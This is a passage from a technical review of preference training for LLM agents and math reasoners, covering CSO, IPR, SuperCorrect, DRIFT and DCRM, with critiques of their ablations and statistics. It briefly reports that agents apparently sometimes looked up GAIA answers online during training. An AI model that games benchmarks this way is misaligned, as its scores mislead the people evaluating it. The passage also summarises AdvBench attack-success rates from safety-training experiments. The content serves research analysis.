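Chen and Yuille removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on the standard StableToolBench tasks with two models.

| Version | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| SFT with the format changes | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without the SFT warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the SFT anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Without format and history changes | 88.0 | 74.4 |

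Without the warm-up, the models produced nothing that the grading program could parse. Chen and Yuille say that the policy's samples drift away from the required format before the preference loss can act. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the untuned 2B model's score of 45.2% on the same benchmark, since the model could evidently already produce parseable calls. Whatever the mechanism, training without the warm-up destroyed that ability.

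Agentic-DPO's preference stage starts from a policy trained by SFT with the format changes, which scores 83.4 and 72.4. Without the supervised anchor loss, preference training lowered these scores to 72.5 and 62.5, even though every chosen turn was correct. Preference training improved on SFT only when combined with the supervised loss.

Chen and Yuille say the anchor stops the expert's action from losing probability. The result of removing the anchor is consistent with likelihood displacement but doesn't establish it. Establishing it would require the expert turns' log-probabilities, recorded during the run without the anchor.

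It is also unclear how much the preference term, which is tiny compared with the anchor, contributes to the full method. Each round skips expert turns on which the policy already agrees with the expert, so the anchor trains only on turns where at least one of four candidates went wrong. This is a form of focused SFT, which could help even without a rejected side. The ablations don't include the obvious test of keeping the skipping rule and dropping the preference loss.

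Removing the format and history changes lowered scores by only 2 or 3 points on the standard tasks, but on the altered tasks the 2B model fell from 85.5% to 76.6%. The changes mainly help the policy handle unfamiliar notation, as intended. They don't explain why ETO's single-turn variant collapsed on WebShop. That variant had a warm-up but no anchor, but Agentic-DPO without its anchor got worse without collapsing. The two experiments also differ in model, benchmark, $\beta$ and how they pick the rejected turn, so the cause of the 8.3 remains unclear.

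### Cost, and the states it never trains on

On τ-bench with the 9B model, a training step of Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long as a step of SFT, while a step of GRPO took 13.6 times as long because it needs new conversations each time. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 to the two texts the model processes per pair, so the figure may leave out the time for sampling candidates between updates. With a quarter of the expert data, Agentic-DPO also matched SFT with the format changes trained on all of it.

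The savings come from never running the agent, which is also the method's main limit. Every pair starts from a state in a demonstration, so the policy never trains on states that only its own behaviour leads to. If the shopping agent tends to open the wrong product on turn 2, Agentic-DPO can teach it to open the right one, because the expert's search results are in the data. It can't teach the agent what to do after opening the wrong product, because the demonstrations don't include that state. The inserted errors help a little, but they are arbitrary wrong calls with a correction already in place, and may be quite different from the policy's habitual mistakes.

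Chen and Yuille accept this limitation and recommend the method for tasks where the demonstrations cover the important decisions. The method tied with GRPO, which does train on the policy's own states. This suggests that τ-bench retail is such a task, at least at the level these models reached, where more than half of the conversations still failed. Mind2Web can't reveal the problem because it scores single steps in recorded sessions, so a policy's earlier mistakes never change its later inputs.

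## Agent experiments with a corrected turn in the policy's failed trajectory

Demonstrations rarely contain the policy's habitual mistakes, so some developers take one of the policy's failed runs and have a stronger model replace the turn that caused the failure. Li and colleagues did this in Critical Step Optimization (CSO), and several newer methods for terminal, web and navigation agents start from the same idea. Work on mathematical reasoning is closely related, since a wrong step in a solution resembles a wrong turn in an agent's run.

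### How Critical Step Optimization builds a pair

The policy is CK-Pro-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B already trained with SFT on about 47,000 agent trajectories. It answers research questions by writing code that browses the web, reads files and calls other tools. One round of data collection has six steps.

1. The policy attempts the training tasks, and the developers keep only the runs that failed.
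2. At every turn of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the history the policy had and proposes five alternative turns.
3. Claude also scores the policy's turn and each alternative from 0 to 1. The score gives 35% of its weight to correct code, 25% to relevance, 20% to following logically from earlier turns, 15% to using the available information and 5% to the quality of the reasoning.
4. The turn becomes a candidate if the policy's version scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
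5. The developers put each alternative above 0.65 in place of the policy's turn, run it, and let the policy continue alone to the end of the task.
6. If the final answer is correct, the alternative becomes the chosen side and the policy's original turn becomes the rejected side.

In the jacket example, the agent's search would probably score well, so turn 1 would not become a candidate. Its "buy now" on turn 3 might score 0.3 and Claude's click on "medium" 0.9. The developers would then click "medium" for the agent and hand back control. If the agent bought the jacket, they would keep the pair. If it bought a hat instead, they would discard the pair, even though Claude's click was right.

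Training uses the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta = 0.5$, five times the value in the earlier worked example. At that value, a pair's gradient weight falls to 0.0025 once the margin reaches 12, so each pair has little further effect after a fairly small change in the policy. That probably limits how much of Claude's phrasing the policy picks up. In the next round, the updated policy produces new failures, and a copy of it serves as the new reference policy.

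### What the success test establishes

An expert's correction can be right but useless to a weaker model. For example, Claude might replace a poor web search with a database query whose output the 8B policy can't interpret. Claude could finish the task from there, but training the policy to write the query would only lead it to a state where it fails. The success test removes such corrections because the policy has to finish the task itself.

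The test doesn't measure how likely the policy is to write the corrected turn. Claude wrote that turn, and the policy might give it a log-probability of −60 both before and after the test. The policy's continuation is on-policy text, but it never enters the pair. Li and colleagues argue that their check avoids training targets that the policy can't reach. This holds for the states after the correction, but the correction itself is still off-policy and has the same text mismatch as any expert's replacement turn.

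One success also doesn't prove that the correction caused it. Suppose the policy would succeed 20% of the time from a certain turn, whatever it did there. If all five alternatives score above 0.65 and each gets one continuation, at least one will succeed in 67% of cases ($1 - 0.8^5$). The natural control is to let the policy rewrite the turn a few times and measure how often it then succeeds, but CSO doesn't include this control.

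In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at competition mathematics problems at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut, without any correction. In the examples they show, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but the success rate dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low. If agents behave similarly, success after a late correction is much stronger evidence that the correction helped than success after an early one, which the agent might have achieved anyway.

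Their method also fixes some failures without a correction from an outside source. It cuts the failed attempt at a chosen point, adds a new user message with a short instruction to solve the problem again, and lets the unchanged model continue. Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Inserting the same kind of instruction into the model's own reasoning had little effect. For an agent, such a continuation could supply a corrected turn in the policy's own words, though the policy would have written it with an extra message in its input.

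### Results on GAIA and XBench

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. Dense step-level DPO uses the same Claude scores as CSO but trains on every turn, without a success test. IPR, which estimates a turn's value by running the agent forward from it, also trains on single turns.

| Model | GAIA, 103 text questions | XBench-DeepSearch, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
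| CK-Pro-8B after SFT | 35.9 | 23 |
| With dense step-level DPO | 38.9 | 25 |
| With IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| With CSO | 49.5 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 41 |

Each question is worth 0.97 points on GAIA, and each task is worth one point on XBench. CSO therefore answered about 51 GAIA questions correctly, compared with 37 for the SFT policy and 46 for IPR. On XBench, it solved six more tasks than the SFT policy and five more than IPR.

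The gain of 14 GAIA questions over SFT is unlikely to be luck, but the gain of five over IPR is less certain. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness from the agent and the live web, but not the uncertainty from testing on few questions. At an accuracy near 50%, 103 questions give a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the lead over IPR. Both methods answered the same questions, so the uncertainty in the difference may be smaller, but estimating it would take question-by-question results. The lead over IPR is similar on both benchmarks, which makes it more credible.

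The published percentages are consistent with 39, 52 and 12 questions at GAIA's three difficulty levels. On those counts, CSO answered six more questions correctly at the easiest level, seven more at the middle level and one more at the hardest.

The scoring prompt instructs Claude to penalise any action that relies on unchecked answers from copies of GAIA on the Hugging Face website. This suggests that agents sometimes found the benchmark's answers online. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether it happened during testing.

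### Removing the score or the success test

To see which filter matters, Li and colleagues removed each in turn.

| Filters | Preference pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Score and success test | 671 | 49.5 |
| Success test only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Score only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

CSO solved about six fewer GAIA questions without the success test, which checks that the policy could finish the task. Training on the unfiltered corrections still beat the SFT policy by nearly 8 points, more than half of CSO's gain. The test also cut the data to a sixth, so the comparison mixes the effect of better pairs with the effect of less training. A run on a random sample of 671 unchecked pairs would separate the two effects, but the ablations don't include one.

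Without the score, the agent answered only one fewer question correctly. The success test alone let through nearly three times as many pairs, including turns where Claude had not rated the policy's action badly or its own alternative highly. Claude may have missed real errors in those turns. Some of the pairs could also be lucky continuations that corrected nothing, which the score would help remove. The score more clearly saves compute, since without it the developers must run continuations from every turn.

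Li and colleagues state that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps. The 671 pairs are 16% of the 4,126 candidates, so the figure appears to be the share of candidates that passed the success test. The share of all steps would be smaller.

The results depend moderately on the other settings. Three alternatives per turn gave 46.6% on GAIA, while five and seven both gave 49.6%. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 gave 48.5%. These thresholds are looser on both sides than the original ones, so every turn that passes the originals should pass these too, but the appendix calls them tighter and reports slightly fewer candidates.

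Scores varied more with the choice of teacher. On the easiest GAIA questions, the SFT policy answered 18 of 39 correctly (46.2%). CSO raised that to 21 (53.8%) with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, 22 (56.4%) with the open model Qwen3-235B and 24 (61.5%) with Claude. The three teachers are too close to rank with confidence, and the improvement with GPT-4.1 is only three questions.

### Token costs

Li and colleagues estimate that one round of data takes about 168 million tokens for CSO, 141 million for dense step-level DPO and 212 million for ETO. CSO uses fewer tokens than ETO because it needs no complete expert runs and continues only from the turns flagged by score.

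These totals are rough at best. The stated workload of 123,000 tasks at 1,381 tokens each comes to 170 million tokens, more than the total for CSO or for dense step-level DPO. The description of CSO's extra token use includes scoring and continuations but leaves out the five alternatives Claude writes at every turn. The totals also count Claude's tokens the same as those from an 8-billion-parameter model, although Claude's are far more expensive.

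### IPR, the predecessor

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) introduced IPR, which scores each turn by averaging the outcomes of several continuations from it. This distinguishes a good turn from a lucky one better than CSO's method, which accepts a single success as proof. But IPR runs continuations from every turn, while CSO runs them only from a few turns chosen using Claude's scores.

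The IPR baseline in the CSO experiments may be a simplified version of the method. Li and colleagues describe it as taking the chosen turns from successful runs and the rejected turns from failed ones, and they don't mention repeated continuations. Elsewhere they credit IPR's stability to rewards estimated by repeated sampling. If the baseline left out the sampling, its 44.6% is weak evidence of how the original method would do on GAIA.

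### Other ways to correct an agent's failed run

Newer methods differ mainly in who writes the correction and who acts after it. *MiRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for agents that work in a command-line terminal, corrects runs in progress. An error localizer checks each step the policy proposes and flags only those likely to lead to failure. From the same point, the teacher then writes a replacement that must pass the same check. If three replacements fail, MiRL discards the run. Otherwise the run continues with the corrected step, so the localizer can find several mistakes in one run. The drawback is that every state after the first correction contains some of the teacher's text. The check also relies on a model's judgement, while CSO relies on the outcome of the task.

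Two methods imitate the teacher without rejected examples and don't try to locate the student's error. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* randomly picks the step at which the expert takes over, and rewrites the history in the expert's format. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* can choose at random, turn by turn, whether the student or the teacher acts, and it saves the teacher's answer at every turn regardless of which one acted. Both are simple to run, but much of the teacher's effort goes to turns the student might have handled well.

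An adviser can also tell the agent what to do and let it write the turn itself. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) cuts a failed run at the mistake and gives written advice to a recovery agent, which continues from there. In one example, the agent kept scrolling through a list of languages, and the advice was to type "Japanese" into the search bar. Advice changes the decision without dictating the wording, so it should produce less text mismatch than a turn Claude wrote in full. The agent won't have the advice in deployment, so it has to be trained to make the same decision on its own.

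*Learning from Failures* (2026) replays the policy's own failed and successful answers as starting points for new attempts at correction, with no outside writer, and rewards the attempts by their results. It first picks tasks that the policy solves some of the time and uses the rest only if those run out. This order suits reinforcement learning, which needs some successes, but it puts off the tasks the policy always fails, where an outside correction can help most.

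*AVERT-VLN* (2026) has the training data most similar to CSO's. It trains agents to navigate buildings using written instructions and camera images. When a check finds that the agent is lost, the method goes back to the last point where the agent was still on course. The chosen side is a corrected decision at that point, such as where in the image to head or which way to turn, and the rejected side is the agent's original output. The loss counts only the decision's tokens, so differences in the surrounding text can't add to the margin. This removes most of the text mismatch, but it needs decisions with a short, fixed form. Separating the decision from its wording is much harder when a turn consists of reasoning and a block of code, as in CSO.

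### Teacher corrections in mathematical reasoning

A solution to a mathematics problem has steps but no environment, so the state is only the problem and the steps so far. *SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from wrong solutions by fine-tuned student models. A teacher model such as o1-mini found the first wrong step, then wrote an analysis of the error and a correction, which became the chosen side. The student's own analysis and correction, written from the same prompt, became the rejected side.

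The teacher saw the correct solution when writing its correction, but the student didn't. The rejected side is the student's attempt to fix the error, not the failed step itself. The pairs therefore teach the model how to criticise a solution, and any improvement in solving problems is indirect. Another model checked each teacher correction against the correct solution and sent back incorrect ones up to three times. With o1-mini as the teacher, this check raised the share of correct corrections on MATH problems from 98.2% to 99.6%.

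The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set. The third column is after adding SFT on about 100,000 solutions that the teacher rewrote with detailed explanations, and the last column is after adding DPO on about 10,000 correction pairs.

| Model | Untuned | Ordinary SFT | SFT on teacher's explanations | With DPO on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.1 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
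| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 54.6 |

DPO added 2.8 to 7.8 points on MATH and 2.3 to 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Yang, Yu and colleagues compared the accuracy of the preference stage with that of Reflexion, which prompts the model to reflect but doesn't train it, and not with that of any other training method. They compared it with Step-DPO, an earlier step-level method, only on a sample problem. A comparison with plain SFT on the teacher's corrections would have shown whether the rejected side of the pairs added anything.

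The models also got better at finding and correcting errors. On 500 wrong solutions from the team's own dataset, Qwen found the wrong step 67% of the time after DPO, up from 43%, and corrected it 46% of the time, up from 12%. The teacher model, o1-mini, wrote the reference corrections, so these figures may partly measure how well Qwen learned to write like o1-mini.

### SFS-DPO and its two variants

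*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduced Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO), which trains in two stages. The first stage is Step-DPO, which teaches the model to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one after the same correct opening. The second stage adds the wrong step to the input. The chosen response acknowledges the mistake and gives the correct step, and the rejected response is the next step of the wrong solution. In an agent equivalent, the input would include a purchase of the wrong size, and the policy would be trained to prefer "I should return this and order a medium" to "Task complete".

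The paper has two variants, and presents one as free of any teacher and the other as teacher-assisted. That sounds like a comparison between self-generated and outside corrections, but the corrected step is the same in both. It comes from the existing Step-DPO dataset, and the teacher-free variant puts a stock phrase in front of it, such as "There is a mistake." The teacher-assisted variant, SFS-DPO-R, inserts an explanation of the error by GPT-4o between the phrase and the step. The experiment therefore measures the value of an explanation. (Step-DPO's own experiments did compare human, GPT-4 and self-generated corrections.)

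Averaged over seven models, the gains over the starting models are small.

| Training | Gain on MATH (points) | Gain on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| SFS-DPO | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| SFS-DPO-R, with explanations | 1.36 | 0.87 |

The explanations raised accuracy on MATH by about a quarter of a point, or 12 questions out of 5,000, and on GSM8K by two or three questions out of 1,319. Some of the comparisons with Step-DPO are statistically significant, but the differences can be tiny. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SFS-DPO's significant lead on GSM8K is five or six questions. A lead that small can be significant only if the two versions differed on at most eight questions. That is possible, since SFS-DPO continues from Step-DPO with a very low learning rate, but it also means that the second stage barely changed the model.

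Training on the correction pairs without the first stage lowered scores. Qwen2-7B-SFT fell from 53.9% to 53.1% on MATH, and the instruction-tuned version also ended below its starting score of 55.7%. A model needs to be reasonably good at single steps before it can benefit from examples of correcting them.

Untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 83.6% on MATH in the SFS-DPO experiments but 55.1% in the SuperCorrect ones, where even the trained version reaches only 70.2%. The gap between the untuned scores presumably comes from the prompts or how answers were extracted, so part of SuperCorrect's largest gain may reflect the model adapting to the test format. Its gains with Llama are more believable because both papers report similar scores for untuned Llama.

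### Corrections of first turns that another policy wrote

A stored correction responds to a particular mistake, and the policy in training may make different ones. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *DRIFT*, using conversations where the user says only that an answer is wrong and the model tries again, up to five times. They cite Kumar and colleagues, who found that SFT on stored corrections suffers from distribution shift and from behavioural collapse, in which the model learns to give a better first answer but makes no meaningful changes on later turns.

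For example, if the shopping agent's stored failures all involve choosing the wrong size, it may learn to fix sizes even though its own usual mistake is going over budget. If the corrected turn is simply a good answer, the agent can lower the loss by giving good answers everywhere, without learning to react to the complaint.

DRIFT avoids foreign mistakes by sampling all its conversations from a frozen copy of the starting policy. It then runs SFT on the final answer of each conversation, with the weight

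$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)/\beta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of conversations sampled for the problem, and the return $R$ rewards correct answers, especially early ones, and penalizes repeated answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a conversation that succeeds on the first answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that fails with a return of zero. Training only on the final answer worked better than training on every turn, because the earlier answers in a successful conversation are all wrong.

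Mu and colleagues report the share of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over six benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-3B, DRIFT scored 60.5%, compared with 54.9% for SFT on five-turn conversations and 60.2% for UFO, an online reinforcement learning method. With Llama-3.1-8B, DRIFT scored 55.6%, five-turn SFT 50.0% and UFO 56.1%. Some of the improvement comes from eliminating wrong answers, because three of the benchmarks test general knowledge, largely with multiple-choice questions, and a model that avoids repeating itself can work through the options. Qwen's largest gain came from elimination, rising from 47.9% to 72.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the mathematics benchmarks, DRIFT beat five-turn SFT by 2.8 points with Qwen and 5.0 with Llama.

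The method's main limitation, which outside corrections are meant to solve, is that it can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the sampled conversations. If every conversation about a problem fails with the same return, the formula gives each a weight of 1, and the policy trains on its own wrong answers. The average gradient from a model's own unselected samples is zero at the start, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. CSO can learn from such a problem if a single turn from Claude is enough for the policy to finish it.

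CSO also has some protection against training on outdated mistakes, because each round begins with new failures from the current policy. The mathematical methods have less protection. SuperCorrect collected its wrong solutions from three tuned models, so each may have trained partly on the others' errors. SFS-DPO used one dataset for seven models, so most of them trained on corrections of mistakes they had never made. Nobody has measured how much this hurts performance with DPO pairs. In DRIFT, sampling new conversations from a partly trained policy was only modestly better than sampling them once.

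## Experiments that change only the source of the chosen side

The agent methods compared so far differ in several ways. ETO takes its chosen side from an expert but also compares whole runs, while Critical Step Optimization (CSO) adds a success test to the expert's text. To measure what an outside author contributes, an experiment has to keep the tasks, states and rejected side the same and change only who writes the chosen side. Li and colleagues ran a test close to this on agents, and the outside author's text worked better. Other teams made similar comparisons with single-turn answers and often found that the policy's own text worked better.

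### Three sources at the same failed steps

Li and colleagues built three versions of CSO's preference pairs from the same failed runs and critical steps, varying only which model wrote the two turns in each pair. The expert was again Claude.

| Chosen turn | Rejected turn | GAIA score | Correct answers out of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's success | Policy's failure | 49.5 | 51 |
| Expert's success | Expert's failure | 46.6 | 48 |
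| Policy's success | Policy's failure | 42.7 | 44 |
| No preference training | | 35.9 | 37 |

When the rejected side came from the policy's failures, using the expert's turns as the chosen side led to seven more correct answers than using the policy's own successful turns. Changing who wrote the rejected side made a difference of only three answers. Training on self-sampled pairs still led to seven more correct answers than the SFT policy gave, half of CSO's total gain.

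The seven-answer gap is at most weak evidence, because each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Since the agents answered the same questions, a sign test is fairer. It counts only the questions that exactly one of the two agents got right. In a single run, a lead of seven is significant at the 5% level only if there are nine or fewer such questions. If there were 25, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. Li and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps somewhat, but they don't report the spread between runs or the same comparison on their other benchmark. The three-answer gap could easily be due to chance.

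The choice of steps also favours the expert. The steps were selected using Claude's own scores, so every step had a good expert turn, but the policy may have had no successful turn at some of them. Li and colleagues don't describe how they obtained the policy's successes or how many pairs each version had. If the policy succeeded at only a third of the steps, the self-sampled version would have trained on about a third of CSO's 671 pairs. A developer would face the same shortage, so the comparison is still useful, but some of the gap may reflect the number of pairs rather than who wrote them.

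When Claude writes both sides of a pair, the policy can't increase the margin much just by sounding like Claude, so these pairs offer a rough check on surface cues. If learning Claude's phrasing had done much harm, removing this shortcut should have raised the score, but the score fell by three answers. One possible reason is that Claude's failed turns are often mistakes the policy would never make, so training against them helps little.

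The policy's own successes were much less useful without a rejected side. After SFT on its complete successful runs, the policy answered 36 GAIA questions correctly, one fewer than before, and its XBench score fell from 23 to 20.

### Outside text in safety training

Outside text did much worse in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They ran SFT on general and safety data, then compared seven ways of building DPO pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human preference labels.

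In three of these, the chosen answer always came from an outside source and the rejected answer from the policy, regardless of which was safer. In the other four, a reward model or human annotators judged the answers. To test safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below are over the six models, and lower is better.

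| Chosen side | Rejected side | Who picked the better answer | Average attack success | Range over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-preferred answer | Policy's answer | Fixed by source | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's answer | Policy's answer | Fixed by source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Policy's answer | Fixed by source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
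| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | Human annotators | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Policy's best answer | Policy's worst answer | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

Each rate is based on only 100 requests, but the differences are large, and self-sampled pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. The same pattern appeared with 10,000 prompts from a second safety dataset. The full results don't include the models' attack rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether the outside answers made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

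These conditions differ in more than the source of the text. Fixing the preference by source means that no one checks whether the outside answer is safer. GPT-4o may refuse a harmful request that the policy also refuses, which creates the kind of pair that made models comply more often in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The missing check might account for much of the gap between the source-fixed pairs and the self-sampled ones, since using a reward model to pick the pairs removed between two thirds and four fifths of that gap, even though both pools include text from outside the policy.

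The ranking among the better methods also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder attack rate, based on stock refusal phrases rather than a judgment of the content. The pool of eleven models had the lowest rate by that measure, at 36% on average, and self-sampled pairs came second at 54%. The three source-fixed methods were still the worst, at 77% to 86%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the constructions with 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Each model's average score differed by no more than 2 percentage points between constructions. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, pairs with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen side beat self-sampled pairs for all six models, averaging 52% against 46%, so GPT-4o's answers did contribute something that the models'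 own answers lacked. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, self-sampled pairs did as well or better every time, though only by about 2 points on average.

### How easily a classifier can tell the two sides apart

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models trained on outside answers learned to recognise who wrote an answer. They tested how easy this would be by training a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones, but its scores for the two overlapped when the policy wrote both.

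The DPO loss showed a similar contrast, dropping nearly to zero within the first few training steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declining slowly on the self-sampled ones. Early saturation is expected when the same difference in wording separates every pair. Despite their very low loss, the models trained on the GPT-4o pairs still complied with more than half of the harmful requests on average.

However, attack success across the six models and the different constructions was lowest at a moderate level of separability. Safety was worse again when the classifier could barely tell the sides apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that those pairs contain little safety-relevant difference or have inconsistent labels.

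They also looked for cues that the policy might be using. On the safety prompts, the policy's answers were longer than the human-preferred ones, and some contained stray role labels and list symbols. The two sets also differed in how closely they addressed the prompt. The team tried removing each difference from the pairs with human-preferred answers, which had given an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths gave 49%, cleaning up the format gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. None of these changes noticeably lowered the rate, and with 100 test requests, even the 9-point rise after cleaning could be chance.

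The controls rule out some simple explanations, at least individually. The answers contain enough information for the classifier to identify their author, but this doesn't show that the policy used that information. Showing that would require comparing the policy's writing before and after training.

### What models pick up from a favoured author

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) made that comparison, but with pairs in which the model being trained wrote neither answer. Huang and Goyal built several datasets from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran DPO on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Some datasets took both answers from one source, and others paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT with answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's.

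| Source of the two answers | How the chosen side was picked | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both from the policy | Reward model | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma | Reward model | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral | Reward model | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from each of Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same Gemma and Mistral answers | Always Gemma | 13.3 | 10.3 |

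The pairs in the last two rows contain the same text. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer in about 70% of them, so always choosing Gemma reversed the preference in the other 30%. That halved Llama-3.2's win rate and left it below the starting model's. Huang and Goyal say that fixed preferences made the models perform worse than the starting models. This is true on three of four measures for each model. The exceptions are AlpacaEval, where Llama-2 improved slightly, and Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, where Llama-3.2 improved.

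As a test of what the models had learned, GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences between a trained model's answers and the original model's. Some were real improvements, such as greater helpfulness or accuracy, while others were changes in style or changes for the worse. When Llama-2 was trained on its own answers, 30% of the differences were improvements, compared with 19% when it was trained to prefer Gemma's answers every time. For Llama-3.2, the figures were 38% and 23%. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, for example, and this difference showed up in the trained model's answers.

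These results are direct evidence that DPO can teach an author's habits along with, or instead of, what makes its answers better. They also show that accurate labels reduce the problem. When the reward model labeled the same Gemma and Mistral text, 29% of Llama-2's differences and 34% of Llama-3.2's were improvements, close to the results with the models' own answers.

Huang and Goyal combine quality and similarity into one score for a pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

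$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A high score means that the answers differ a lot in quality relative to how much their text differs overall. For Llama-2, the average log-probability difference was 32 between two of its own answers and 226 between Gemma's and Mistral's. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, stronger than any of its three parts had alone.

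Choosing pairs by this score made outside text more useful. Llama-3.2's win rate rose from 20.0 to 24.5 when Huang and Goyal sampled more answers from Gemma and Mistral and picked the pair with the highest score. Training on self-sampled pairs chosen the same way gave 24.8. Part of the rise came from having more candidates to choose from, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison with the original pairs unfair. Llama-2's win rate was 14.8 when they selected self-sampled pairs by similarity alone, compared with 22.4 when the score also included the reward difference. This suggests that a small edit to a turn is useful only if it fixes something that matters.

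### Another model's text on both sides

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested training on another model's answers in several languages. The policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen side, and the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected side. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, once on its own answers and once on answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. Both sides of each pair came from the same model, so this experiment changes the source of the rejected side as well.

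The largest gain with aya-3B's answers was 1.7 points, in Danish, and most of the other changes were close to zero. The largest gain with EuroLLM's own answers was 3.6 points, in Italian. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the results depend on whether the policy wrote the text, not on the quality of the data. Their numbers support this less clearly than their paper suggests. The next table shows the change from the untuned model after training on all the languages together, averaged across seven languages.

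| Source of the answers | DPO on pairs | SFT on the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B (the policy) | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| aya-3B | +0.2 | −6.8 |

For DPO, the difference between the two sources is only 0.2 points, and aya-3B's text gave the better result in Danish and Italian. The effects of source and quality also can't be separated in this experiment. Before training, aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM in every language, so its best answers may have been worse examples.

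The source of the chosen side had a far larger effect on SFT than on DPO. This would make sense if aya-3B's habits mostly cancel when they appear on both sides of a pair, whereas SFT trains the model to copy them. But the SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than the DPO runs, so DPO may have done less damage because it changed the model less.

The Claude-only pairs in CSO and the pairs in the two experiments with a shared outside author were written entirely by an outside model. All three sets worked to some degree, though usually less well than the best alternative.

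### Better chosen answers against the policy's own mistakes

If an outside author writes better answers than the policy, the gain in quality might outweigh the drawback of training on unfamiliar text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures how much answer quality matters. Its experiments start from an SFT-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each UltraFeedback prompt has five answers of different quality, ranked by a reward model, and most come from other models.

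When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best one, improving the rejected answer from the worst to the second best lowered the win rate from 36.5 to 33.6. In a further comparison, widening or narrowing the quality gap by replacing only the rejected answers changed the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen answers at a roughly constant gap changed it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

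In another set of runs, the policy wrote the rejected answers in 10% or 20% of the pairs. With high-quality outside chosen answers, this raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 and 39.2, respectively. With low-quality ones, the win rate rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose slightly with high-quality chosen answers, but TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points.

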